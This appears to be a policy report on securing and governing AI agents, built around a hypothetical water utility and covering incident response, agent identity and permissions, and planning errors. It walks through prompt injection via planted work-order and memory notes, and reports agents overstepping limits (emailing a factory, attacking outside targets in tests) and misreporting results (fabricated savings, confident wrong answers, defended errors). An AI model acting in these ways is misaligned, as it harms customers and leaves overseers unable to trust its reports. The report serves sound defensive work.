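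The agencies also ask for clear written instructions that cover the scope of the task and any restrictions. The Replit case shows that such instructions guarantee little, but they can help settle later disputes about what was allowed. If the utility has written down that only planners may contact customers, nobody needs to argue about whether the email to the factory broke an implicit limit.

Finally, the operator should decide in advance which response each event triggers and have software enforce it. At the utility, a single refused request might only produce a log entry, while an attempt to approve an outage would suspend the agent's account until a planner had investigated. An overly sensitive suspension rule would stop the agent every few days, and staff would soon look for a way around it.

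The second practice is to prepare people, through criteria for recognising incidents and rating their severity, drills, a channel for reports from outside, and partnerships with independent auditors. A useful drill for the utility could start with a night-time call from the factory about a strange email. The shift supervisor would have to know that the agent exists, who owns it and how to suspend its account. In many organisations, at least one of these facts would be known only to someone who is off duty.

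Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research as auditors, instead of established cyber security firms. The utility cannot audit its supplier's model in any depth, but it can pay an ordinary security firm to check whether its own maintenance system enforces the limits on the agent's account. That is probably the more valuable test for a deployer.

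### Detecting, stopping and restarting

The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors. Frontier developers struggle with both because of the volume of data. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that these companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in test environments. A second model can read millions of transcripts, but it may miss the same problems as the first. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

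The utility has an easier job because its agent does three or four kinds of task. Simple rules can catch much of its unusual behavior: a search of payroll records, a burst of refused calls, or a request filed without a simulation beforehand. Staff could validate the monitor by making a forbidden call from a test account and checking whether the alarm goes off. They would secure it by keeping the logs where the agent's account can't write. These rules won't catch a harmful request that looks routine, so the supervisor still needs to check requests against the simulation.

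In the response stage, practice five is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice six is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. If the utility deletes the agent's environment immediately, it may lose the memory file and the text in the model's context, which it needs to tell a control incident from an injection, but if it copies everything first, the agent may continue to act. The utility can avoid most of this conflict by suspending the agent's account and then preserving the files.

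After the utility closes the agent's program, the agent's credential may still work from elsewhere, and its outage requests will still be in the supervisor's queue, looking normal. To shut the agent down fully, the utility would have to revoke the credential, put the open requests on hold and check the overhauls already scheduled on the agent's advice. Planners also need a way to work without it.

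Stopping too much can also cause harm, as Japan's AI Safety Institute points out in its incident-response guidance. Unlike the American practices, this guidance names organisations that deploy and operate AI as part of its main audience. The institute argues that existing frameworks, including NIST's general guide to incident response, do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour may be uncontrollable. A company that can't establish how far an incident has spread may suspend everything connected to it. The institute therefore proposes judging systems by their observability and controllability, which roughly mean whether the operator can see what the AI is doing and whether the operator can contain it. A log that links every outage request to the agent's run would let the utility suspend six doubtful requests and leave the other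 forty alone.

For recovery, the guidance lists one practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. It also calls for executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have informed them of the risks. This makes sense even for a scheduling tool, because the planner who depends on the agent has a strong interest in getting it back, and a senior manager can better weigh another week of manual scheduling against the risk of repeating the incident. Restarting also affects continuity of assurance. If the utility narrows the agent's permissions, clears its memory or moves to a newer model, the January approval no longer describes the agent being restarted.

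### Voluntary reporting

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. After the email to the factory, the affected parties would include the factory and perhaps other customers whose water pressure depended on its answer. The utility should also tell the agent's supplier, because the supplier's other customers may be running the same model with similar tools.

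These voluntary practices don't replace legal duties. An incident that disrupts the water supply or exposes personal data may trigger reporting deadlines under other rules, whatever its cause. The voluntary practices matter most for incidents that don't trigger those deadlines and for near-misses, which other operators could learn from before a failure occurs.

Companies have mixed incentives to report such events. Disclosure mostly benefits others, while the company that discloses faces embarrassment and possibly worse consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their summer incidents, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to investigate them. An investigation may well be justified, but it could discourage other companies from publishing near-misses. Public reports therefore probably undercount control incidents, especially those that no outsider could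 have detected.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on a May meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. It lists the sharing of incident information as future work. The US practices therefore encourage companies to report incidents, but there is not yet a settled system for sharing what is learned from the reports.

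### What affected third parties can expect

An incident may harm people who have no relationship with the company that ran the agent. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving these victims dangerously exposed.

One of the practices is coordinating with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that organisations create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and supply information. If every developer followed this advice, victims would be able to contact the developer, and the developer might contact them first.

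However, a reporting channel helps only a victim who knows whose agent was involved. The maintainer in the British case would have seen a code contribution from a stranger and messages from what appeared to be several people, with nothing to suggest a government test of an Anthropic model. Until the organisation running the agent notices the incident and makes contact, the victim is investigating what looks like an ordinary attack by an unknown person. How soon the victim learns otherwise therefore depends on how well the developer monitors its agents. Cyber security experts told Johnson's publication that the summer's test environments lacked proper controls and outside monitoring.

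The victim also depends on the agent's operator for evidence. Its own logs show what arrived, but the operator holds the transcript of what the agent did and where else it went. Because the practices are voluntary, they give the victim no right to see that transcript or even to be notified. The criticism is valid on this point, although agencies could not have created such a right through voluntary guidance.

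Responsibility is even less clear when one company develops the agent and another deploys it. If the utility's agent emails the factory, the utility chose the task, a software company built the agent, and another company trained the model. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to investigate and explain. NIST says it still has to clarify how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users.

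Victims in the United States cannot count on the courts to fill the gap either. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer-protection regulation or new legislation against the developers, with no clear answer under existing law. The Act, the main federal law against hacking, was written for people who access a computer intentionally, and in a control incident it may be hard to find a person who intended the access. In the meantime, a utility can settle some of these matters in its contract with the supplier, including who keeps the transcripts, who informs outsiders and how quickly the supplier must tell the utility about an incident at another customer.

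## How should an agent be identified and its permissions kept current?

When an unexpected outage request appears in the water utility's queue, staff need to know which program filed it, whether it was allowed to, and whom it was acting for. Authentication checks that a caller is the person or program it claims to be, usually by testing whether it holds a secret key. Authorisation determines whether that caller may take a particular action. Attribution links the action to the agent that took it and the person on whose authority it acted.

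### Why a borrowed login fails

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's password. If the utility's agent logs in as a planner, the maintenance system authenticates the planner, who may not be at work. It authorises everything the planner may do, which probably includes much that the agent never needs. It also attributes the agent's requests to the planner, who can't show that they came from the agent. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials. Agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account cause the same problems, even if nobody gave them a password.

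An agent that uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, doesn't impersonate anyone. But if several programs share the account, authentication shows only that the caller holds the shared key. The account's permissions grow to cover what all the programs need, and the log doesn't show which program took an action.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that connects a procurement assistant on a tight deadline by reusing a service account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's delegated authority and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. No attacker was involved, but the agent had no named sponsor, its credentials were long-lived, and the evidence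 was scattered across chat traces and tool logs. Despite the paper's title, a service account used only by this agent, with narrow rights and a named owner, would have prevented much of the damage.

### Following one outage request

Suppose the utility sets its agent up properly. The overhaul of pump 3 is due, and the agent's program starts at 6 a.m.

The program first needs an identity. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks facts that the operating system can confirm, such as the account the program runs under and the software image it started from, against a list that the utility's engineers registered earlier. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate in the agent's name and renews it automatically. Engineers therefore don't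 have to leave a password in a configuration file, where NIST says keys and tokens often lie unprotected.

The certificate establishes that the utility's registered program is calling, but not what the program may do or for whom. It also doesn't cover a model that the supplier hosts elsewhere, so the supplier could replace the model without the certificate changing.

The agent gets its permission through OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting one program limited access to another. The planner signs in once at the utility's authorisation server using OpenID Connect, a protocol built on OAuth, without sharing the password with the agent. The server shows the planner what the agent would be allowed to do, and the planner approves it. The agent's program then presents its certificate to the server and receives an access token, a signed record that can contain the planner's identity, the agent's identity,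 the system that should accept the token, a list of permissions called scopes, and an expiry time.

The planner isn't there at 6 a.m. to approve access again, so the agent also needs a lasting way to obtain new access tokens. OAuth usually provides this through a refresh token, which here gives the agent its standing access. The utility could instead let the agent act on its own authority, but then the token would no longer identify a planner, and attribution would depend on a separate record of who owns the agent.

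OAuth leaves the utility to decide whether someone who steals a token can use it, and how much each token permits. Anyone who holds an ordinary bearer token can use it, but an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the caller to prove that it also holds a matching private key. A scope for filing outage requests might cover every pump in the network, but with another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, the token could permit only one request, for pump 3, in the second week of March.

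The agent reaches the maintenance system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling tools. A small program called an MCP server offers the tools "search work orders" and "file outage request". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the protocol's main method of authorising agents. Under the protocol's November 2025 specification, the agent's program must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. The server must not pass the agent's token on to the maintenance system, and needs a separate token for that call. These rules prevent a token issued for one system from giving access to another.

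But authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the same machine as the agent normally take credentials from their environment. The rules have also changed between versions, so a company should ask its supplier which version a product follows.

Suppose the work order contains the attacker's note about pump 4. The request for pump 4 passes every check, because the certificate is genuine, the planner consented, and the token has the right destination and a scope that covers outage requests. A token limited to pump 3 would stop the request, provided that ordinary software copied the pump number from the original work order. If the model chose the token's details, the note could influence those too.

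### Checking at start-up or at every call

A permission the utility grants can become outdated within hours. Suppose the planner whose authority the agent relies on moves to another department at noon. If the agent's program checked its rights at 6 a.m. and stored the answer, it would keep filing requests all afternoon, even though the planner no longer had that authority. The customer-support agent in section two failed in this way. If the maintenance system checked every call against current records, it would reject the first request after noon.

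The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. Other systems query this service to check whether a caller may take a particular action. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, has a specification called AuthZEN that defines a common format for these queries.

A token is also a stored decision, so replacing stored decisions with tokens doesn't remove the problem. Many systems accept a token after checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. If tokens last 15 minutes, the maintenance system may act on information up to 15 minutes old.

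Checking every call adds traffic, and the agent stops working whenever the decision point is unavailable. The extra traffic hardly matters for an agent that makes a few hundred calls a day, so the utility could accept 15-minute tokens for reading work orders and require a live check for each outage request. Even a live check depends on current records. If the personnel department doesn't enter the planner's move until Friday, every check before then will give the wrong result.

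### What short-lived credentials achieve

Suppose an attacker copies a credential that the utility replaces every 90 days. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in that period, the stolen credential remains valid for another 45 days on average. By the same reasoning, a stolen token that lasts 15 minutes remains valid for another 7.5 minutes on average, which is 8,640 times shorter.

The advantage can be even greater in practice, because a key that a program accidentally writes to a log may sit there for weeks before someone finds it, and a 15-minute token would have expired by then. But an attacker who steals the refresh token, or whatever else the program uses to obtain new tokens, can get new ones when the old ones expire.

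The calculation also assumes that the attacker steals a copy of the credential. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead influences the agent that holds it. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the agent's memory and nobody notices for 45 days. The agent requests a new token every 15 minutes, or 4,320 times in all, and the authorisation server grants every request because it comes from the genuine agent. DPoP doesn't help either, because the agent holds the right private key.

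The attacker then has access for as long as the hijacking goes unnoticed, plus the time left on the last token. Short token lifetimes reduce only the access that remains after discovery. Once the utility discovers the hijacking and tells the authorisation server to refuse renewals, the agent loses access within 15 minutes, even to systems that never check back with the server. With a 90-day key, the utility would have to get every system that accepts the key to reject it. Limiting the damage before discovery requires narrow permissions and checks on each request.

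### Passing authority to another agent

The utility's maintenance agent sometimes asks a purchasing agent to order parts. Suppose the planner may spend up to $5,000, the maintenance agent may request parts worth up to $1,000, and the purchasing agent can spend $20,000 because it buys for the whole company. An order for pump 3 should be limited to $1,000, the lowest limit in the delegation chain. If the finance system checks only the purchasing agent's account, it will apply the $20,000 limit, making the purchasing agent a confused deputy.

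OAuth's token exchange standard can prevent this. The maintenance agent's program gives its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one that the purchasing agent can use for this order. The new token can identify the planner as the person whose authority is in use, the purchasing agent as the current actor and the maintenance agent as an earlier actor. An investigator can then see the maintenance agent's part in the order, but under the standard, systems must not use earlier actors when deciding on access. The $1,000 limit therefore has to be written into the new token's permissions.

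The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. A delegated permission should also expire no later than the one it came from. Otherwise, the planner could withdraw the maintenance agent's authority on Wednesday while the purchasing agent kept ordering until Friday. Revoking the planner's original grant doesn't automatically cancel tokens already issued further down the chain, so the finance system must either check the chain again or accept only short-lived tokens.

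These controls are weaker between companies. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the details of the original authorisation through a series of calls. But their use across organisations is a gap, according to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which was written by the people designing an identity framework for agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. If the utility's purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's agent, the supplier may have no standard way to check that the planner authorised it.

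### Keeping track of live agents and what they did

An organization needs to know which agents exist before it can revoke their access. The five governments' agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its approved roles, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. At the utility, this could reveal an agent that an engineer set up for a trial and never registered, or an entry for an agent that the utility retired months ago but whose account still works.

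A useful entry would list the agent's owner, supplier, tools and permissions, and the date its permissions lapse unless someone renews them. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is an existing standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across several systems at once. Without something like it, an administrator might close the agent's account in the maintenance system and forget the one in the simulation.

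Large organisations find it difficult to identify AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

The registry shows who is responsible for an agent, but attributing an action also requires a record of it. For the outage of pump 3, the log should identify the agent, the planner whose authority it used, the permission that applied, the work order that started the run and the supervisor who approved the outage. All the systems involved should record the same run number so that an investigator can match the simulation with the request. The log should also include changes to the agent's permissions, because an investigator who sees only today's permissions can't tell whether the agent had the same ones in March.

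Booth and colleagues ask how organisations can make agents log both their actions and their intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter. The maintenance system can record the actions itself, and the agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs. Intent is harder to log, because the model's explanation of a request is also generated text. After an injection, the explanation might present the outage of pump 4 as routine maintenance. A copy of what the agent had read is better evidence, but it takes more storage and may contain confidential data.

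### Can a human approver catch the errors?

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or where an error would be serious, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that could classify its own requests might label the outage of pump 4 as routine. The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions. The utility's agent would get permission to file an outage request only after someone approved that particular request, and would lose the permission after filing it.

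NIST warns that when agents ask for approval too often, people develop consent fatigue and click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to attacks in which criminals flood an employee's phone with login prompts until the employee accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no figures on how often people wrongly approve agents' requests.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the radiologists could see the images and ignore the suggestions. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct only 19.8% of the time and the most experienced group 45.5%.

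The mammogram experiment is a strong reason not to count approval as a near-certain safeguard, even with expert approvers, although a wrong pump number in an outage request may be easier to spot than a subtle abnormality in a mammogram. The experiment also suggests that the supervisor should look at the state of the network before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the utility should measure how well its approvers do. For example, it could occasionally put a harmless but faulty request into the queue during a drill and see whether anyone refuses it.

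Approvers also need enough time. If 40 requests arrive in a day and each needs ten minutes, checking them takes almost seven hours, more than a shift supervisor can spare. Software could approve requests that leave plenty of spare pumping capacity and refuse those that clearly break a rule. If that leaves four uncertain cases, the supervisor needs 40 minutes. The rules would decide the other 36, so the utility should review a sample of them afterwards.

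A person can also reduce the number of prompts by approving a plan, which NIST compares to a flight plan, before the agent starts. This works for a routine overhaul with predictable steps, but less well when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something outside the plan. Existing standards handle that case poorly. *Assembly Required* reports that an OpenID protocol for asking a user's approval on a separate device comes close to handling it, but doesn't fit an agent that needs approval mid-task.

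Requests to people can also create a security problem. MCP has a feature called elicitation for asking a user for more information during a task. If the user supplies a password in response, the agent can impersonate the user, and the utility again has an agent using a borrowed login. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### NIST's project so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. The paper proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. Much of it consists of questions, and it offers no guidance that an organisation could follow. One question is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Another concerns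 an agent that combines data from several sources, because a user might be allowed to see each source but not the combined answer.

The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP. The proposed uses are office work, security analysis and software development, all inside an organisation that controls its agents. The first phase does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, and none of the examples involves industrial equipment.

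Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the digital identity software company SpruceID, draws on the company's experience of designing identity systems that can be adapted for agents. Aegis Labs (2026) argues that identity systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents, and proposes treating agents as a separate class of actor with its own authorisation model.

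A separate NIST request for information, on agent security in general, drew similar answers. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare asked for unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026) said in its own filing that agents depend on identity systems for detailed permission decisions, but many organisations haven't yet fully deployed those systems.

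The August post drew on the comments and argued that the best way to prepare for agents is to fix old problems such as shared logins and permanent keys. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

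By mid-November, NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting further feedback on a rolling basis. It had not yet published a draft project description, so the practice guide promised in the concept paper, with worked examples from the laboratory, is still some way off. Companies already connecting agents therefore have to choose their own combination of standards.

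### Adapt the old standards or design new ones?

Identity specialists disagree about whether OAuth and related protocols can be extended to cover agents. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independent proposals are both named AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's is a new protocol that the OpenID Foundation is now considering as an input to its own work.

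Hardt's draft, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), would give an agent an identity that a new service can recognise without prior registration. The draft contrasts agents with ordinary software, whose developers know in advance which services it will call, so they can register it with each one and set its permissions before the first request. An agent may instead discover services while it runs, work across several organisations, and need a decision long after the user has gone.

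The IETF's AI Identity Management System (AIMS) combines existing standards where it can. According to *Assembly Required*, its rule is to use any standard that works and to identify real gaps openly. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) takes the same approach to calls between agents, combining OAuth with the IETF's work on workload identity.

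Existing standards have a large practical advantage because companies already run them and security researchers have spent years finding their weaknesses. But developers tend to fill each gap with another extension. *Agent identity standardisation efforts*, a post by an identity practitioner, warns that these protocols were already too complex for many developers to implement well, and that agents are making them more complex. A new protocol might be simpler, at least at first, but every service would have to adopt it before agents could rely on it.

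For the water utility, adapting existing standards is the better choice. Its agent uses a few known systems that its engineers can register in advance, so the main argument for AAuth doesn't apply. That argument is much stronger for an agent that searches the internet for a spare part and orders it from a supplier the utility has never dealt with. NIST's project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now, so its success would show that existing standards work in the cases that suit them best, but not whether they work in harder ones.

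A new protocol also wouldn't settle what an agent's authority is for. *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, an essay comparing AAuth with OAuth, tentatively judges AAuth the better basis for authorising agents, but argues that it would still need a lasting record of the agent's mission. If that record limited the agent to pump 3 and a particular week, software could check both limits and reject the request for pump 4. If the mission were "keep the pumps in good condition", almost any outage request would fit.

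## What can go wrong when agents work with plans and simulations?

A planning agent can cause harm without changing any equipment, because people and other software act on its output. At the water utility, the operator, the repair crew and the purchasing agent all rely on the simulation without rerunning it. If the plan is wrong, customers may lose water pressure weeks after the agent has finished.

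A plan can also do harm through what it leaves out. Grid planners run studies to find the failures their network couldn't survive, then reinforce lines or keep power stations in reserve. If a study misses one of those failures, nobody prepares for it, and a supervisor can't prevent the mistake by refusing a faulty request, because there isn't one.

### Agents that run engineering studies

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, a research system for power-flow studies, which compute how electricity would move through a grid for a given demand and set of power stations. A planner types a goal in plain English, and a language model responds with a structured command, such as one to switch off a line. Ordinary software checks that the command is valid for this network, applies it to a copy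 of the network file and runs the simulation. The model receives a 15-to-30-line summary and chooses the next command. In the tests, it had at most 20 rounds.

This design uses established software for the physics calculations and protects the original file. The model still chooses which cases to simulate and draws conclusions from the results, and its mistakes occurred in those steps.

The researchers gave four models three tasks each on a synthetic 200-node grid that represents part of Illinois. One task was to take lines out of service one at a time and identify the most critical ones. All four models found the line whose loss raised costs most, by 21.6%. But two other outages left the grid with no workable way to meet demand, which can mean a blackout. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each found one of the two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither. The researchers think the models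 put cost first because the goal mentioned it first. The grid has only 246 branches, so a simple program could have tested every one.

Another was a trick task in which the agents had to cut costs by adjusting the output of generators that were already at their cheapest setting. Two models correctly reported no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched generators off and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. A manager who saw only the reported saving might have approved a plan that gave up much of the grid's large reserve of spare running generation.

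Konjicija and Peleš conclude that all four models performed well, although they call the results preliminary. Their conclusion seems generous for the outage task, since finding possible blackouts is a main reason to run such a study. The models did better on the third task, about changes in wind, where the simulation software computed all the scenarios at once and they couldn't skip any.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search more systematically. It uses the term "false-safe" for an agent's unsupported conclusion that a dangerous case is secure. The test grid has 46 branches, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous outages. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, random choice found 8%, and a short script found 52% by ranking pairs according to how heavily loaded their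 lines were. GPT-5.5 usually found a case almost as severe as the worst one, but its results varied widely between versions of the same grid. The test used a simplified electrical model, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a real control area.

In production and staff scheduling, models' success depends heavily on the type of problem. *SCHEDBench* (2026) measured how often models produced a schedule that broke none of the stated rules. GPT-5.5 did so in 61.5% of cases overall. Its rate was 98% on job-shop problems, which assign jobs to machines, but only 20% on one group of project-scheduling problems, and it solved just one of 21 timetabling problems. Overhauls that compete for the same crews resemble project scheduling more than job-shop work. Ordinary software can easily catch many of these errors by checking the finished schedule against written rules, but it will miss violations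 of any rule that wasn't written down.

WaterAdmin, a system tested on a simulated water network, gives the language model a smaller role. The model reads descriptions of local events and predicts whether demand will be low, normal or high. A separately trained optimiser then sets the pumps and valves. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report far lower energy use and far fewer cases of excessive pressure than with the simulator's built-in rules. However, pressure fell below the minimum in 14.95% of readings, compared with 3.09% under the built-in rules. The language model's forecasts didn't cause this, because the optimiser did slightly worse without them. A planner who read only that the system improved "pressure reliability" could miss the increase in low pressure, the result that matters most to customers at the end of the pipe.

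Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the error rates may have fallen. But when a script can check every case, a planner has little reason to use a model to select which ones to skip.

### Removing pump A

Suppose one of the utility's pumping stations has three pumps, A, B and C, which can each supply 500 cubic metres an hour. Demand is 900, and pump B is out for repair. The agent simulates an overhaul of pump A as if pump B were working, finds that B and C can supply 1,000, and files the request.

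| Cubic metres an hour | In the simulation | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 0 | 0 |
| Pump B | 500 | 0 |
| Pump C | 500 | 500 |
| Total supply | 1,000 | 500 |
| Demand | 900 | 900 |
| Difference | 100 spare | 400 short |

If the reservoir holds 2,000 cubic metres of usable water, it will be empty after five hours.

The simulation calculated correctly, but from outdated information about the station. This can happen even if the digital twin receives fresh data every morning. Two pumps are enough to meet demand, so one is normally idle, and a list of running pumps shows pump B as off whether it is on standby or dismantled. The twin needs data on which pumps are able to run. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes how operating data can keep a water-network model continuously calibrated, but calibrating flows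 and pressures wouldn't reveal whether an idle pump can run.

Most of the utility's other safeguards would also miss the error. The agent has a valid identity and permission to file the request. The supervisor can compare the request with the simulation, but both contain the same mistake. A rule against two open outage requests would catch the error if the repair of B had been filed as an outage request, but not if B broke down overnight and a crew opened an emergency work order.

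Comparing the simulation's list of available pumps with the current repair records would have caught the problem. Ordinary software could do this before accepting any outage request. It would find B's open work order, remove B from the simulation and get a supply of 500 against a demand of 900. Since B could also fail after the approval, the software should repeat the comparison just before an operator stops pump A. The operator can also start B and confirm its flow before stopping A, which works even if the repair records are wrong.

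AgentiGrid has a similar weakness in principle because it lists the offline generators only once, at the start of each session. This hardly matters in a study that lasts a few minutes, but an agent with standing access might keep a session open for days, and the list could become outdated.

### Incomplete and altered data

The agent could make the same mistake with an up-to-date model if a tool returned only part of the data. Suppose the maintenance system has 80 open work orders but returns only the first 50, and B's repair is number 63. The agent receives no error message and has no obvious reason to look further.

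Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on tasks involving files, databases and web services, and deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer that the agent presented as fact. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 after reading half the rows, when the correct total was $48,750. When the system denied access outright, agents mostly admitted they had no answer. An agent may therefore be safer with a tool that fails completely than with one that returns incomplete data.

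The researchers then added a monitor that checked answers against tool outputs, largely with ordinary code. Across all the faults, it cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. One of its checks recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved, but it would also get $32,000, because both calculations leave out the same rows. The utility could fix this by having the maintenance system send the number of matching work orders along with the list. Software would then refuse to start a simulation with only 50 of the 80 records.

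An attacker can also alter data without planting an instruction. If someone changed pump C's capacity in the digital twin from 500 to 1,000, the simulation would wrongly show that C could meet demand alone. A filter that checks for suspicious text would miss the change because only a number is different. The utility could keep an approved copy of values that rarely change, such as pump capacities, and compare it with the twin before each study. It could also compare the twin's predictions with measured flows, which would expose the false capacity the next time C ran.

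### Wrong results that look right

An agent may draw the wrong conclusion from good data. It might misread a unit, report an average that hides one bad hour, or build the simulation incorrectly. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists recurring failures when language models write simulation inputs, such as assigning a valid value to the wrong region. Such errors can go unnoticed because the simulation still runs to completion.

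Agents can defend these errors persuasively. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that introduced an inverted formula into a simulation of a chemical coating. The simulated coating grew about 200 times faster than expected, although the simulation finished normally and its mass balance was almost perfect. When challenged, the agent justified the result with an argument from chemistry. Challenged twice more, it made the argument more elaborate and did not correct the error. Asking the utility's agent whether it is sure about a simulation would therefore add little protection.

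Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, found an error that even comparison with measurements wouldn't reveal. They asked agents to build models of physical devices from a description and recorded data. One agent's model of an electric drive matched the measurements to within 1.03 times the sensor noise and passed further tests that no agent had seen. But the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is physically impossible.

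In a motor of this type, the same constant determines both the voltage at a given speed and the torque at a given current. The agent had treated it as two separate numbers and fitted each to the data. Errors elsewhere in the model compensated, so it still reproduced the measured curves. The model would be unreliable for a redesigned motor, since its parameters no longer described real parts. A simple comparison of power in and power out exposed the problem. The equivalent check for the hydraulic model is whether the water entering the network equals the water leaving it plus any change in storage.

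The agents often had all the evidence they needed. Of 58 failed runs by AI models that had succeeded elsewhere, 39 ended with the agent delivering a model that didn't fit its own data closely enough. The task had stated the noise level but not how close a fit was acceptable. When Frochte and Schmidt added an explicit threshold in a follow-up, more of the delivered models passed. An instruction to "check that pressure is adequate" is similarly vague, so the utility should give a minimum pressure for each part of town.

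Automated checks can catch many errors of this kind. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that checks on whether a problem was mathematically sound and its solution accurate cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% of 134 test cases. But the calculation for pump A would pass such checks because its mathematics was correct.

### Mistaking a live system for a simulated one

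NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025) describes digital twins that only display an object, twins that simulate or monitor it, and twins that send it commands. The call "set pump A to off" might change a number in one twin but stop a real pump through another. An agent that has run hundreds of harmless trials may be unable to tell from the tool's description that its next call will affect real equipment.

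The utility's agent can't command pumps, but it could still confuse a test with live work. Suppose engineers try a new version of the agent on a copy of the maintenance system, but someone leaves the live system's address in a configuration file. The agent files 30 trial requests, which appear in the supervisor's queue looking the same as real ones.

Telling the agent that it is in a test doesn't prevent this, as the attacks by Anthropic's models on real companies showed. Separate credentials are more reliable, because if the live system rejects the test account, a wrong address produces an error message instead of 30 requests. The live system could also mark its responses as live, which would help both the agent and people reading the logs.

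None of the grid, scheduling or water studies above measured how often agents make this mistake, because their agents worked only with simulated systems.

### Flaws in digital-twin software

Eclipse BaSyx is open-source software for building industrial digital twins. The Eclipse Foundation's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Eclipse BaSyx V2* describes two serious flaws in its Java server. The first let an attacker without an account write files outside the intended folder, which could give the attacker control of the whole server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7411* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database, gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

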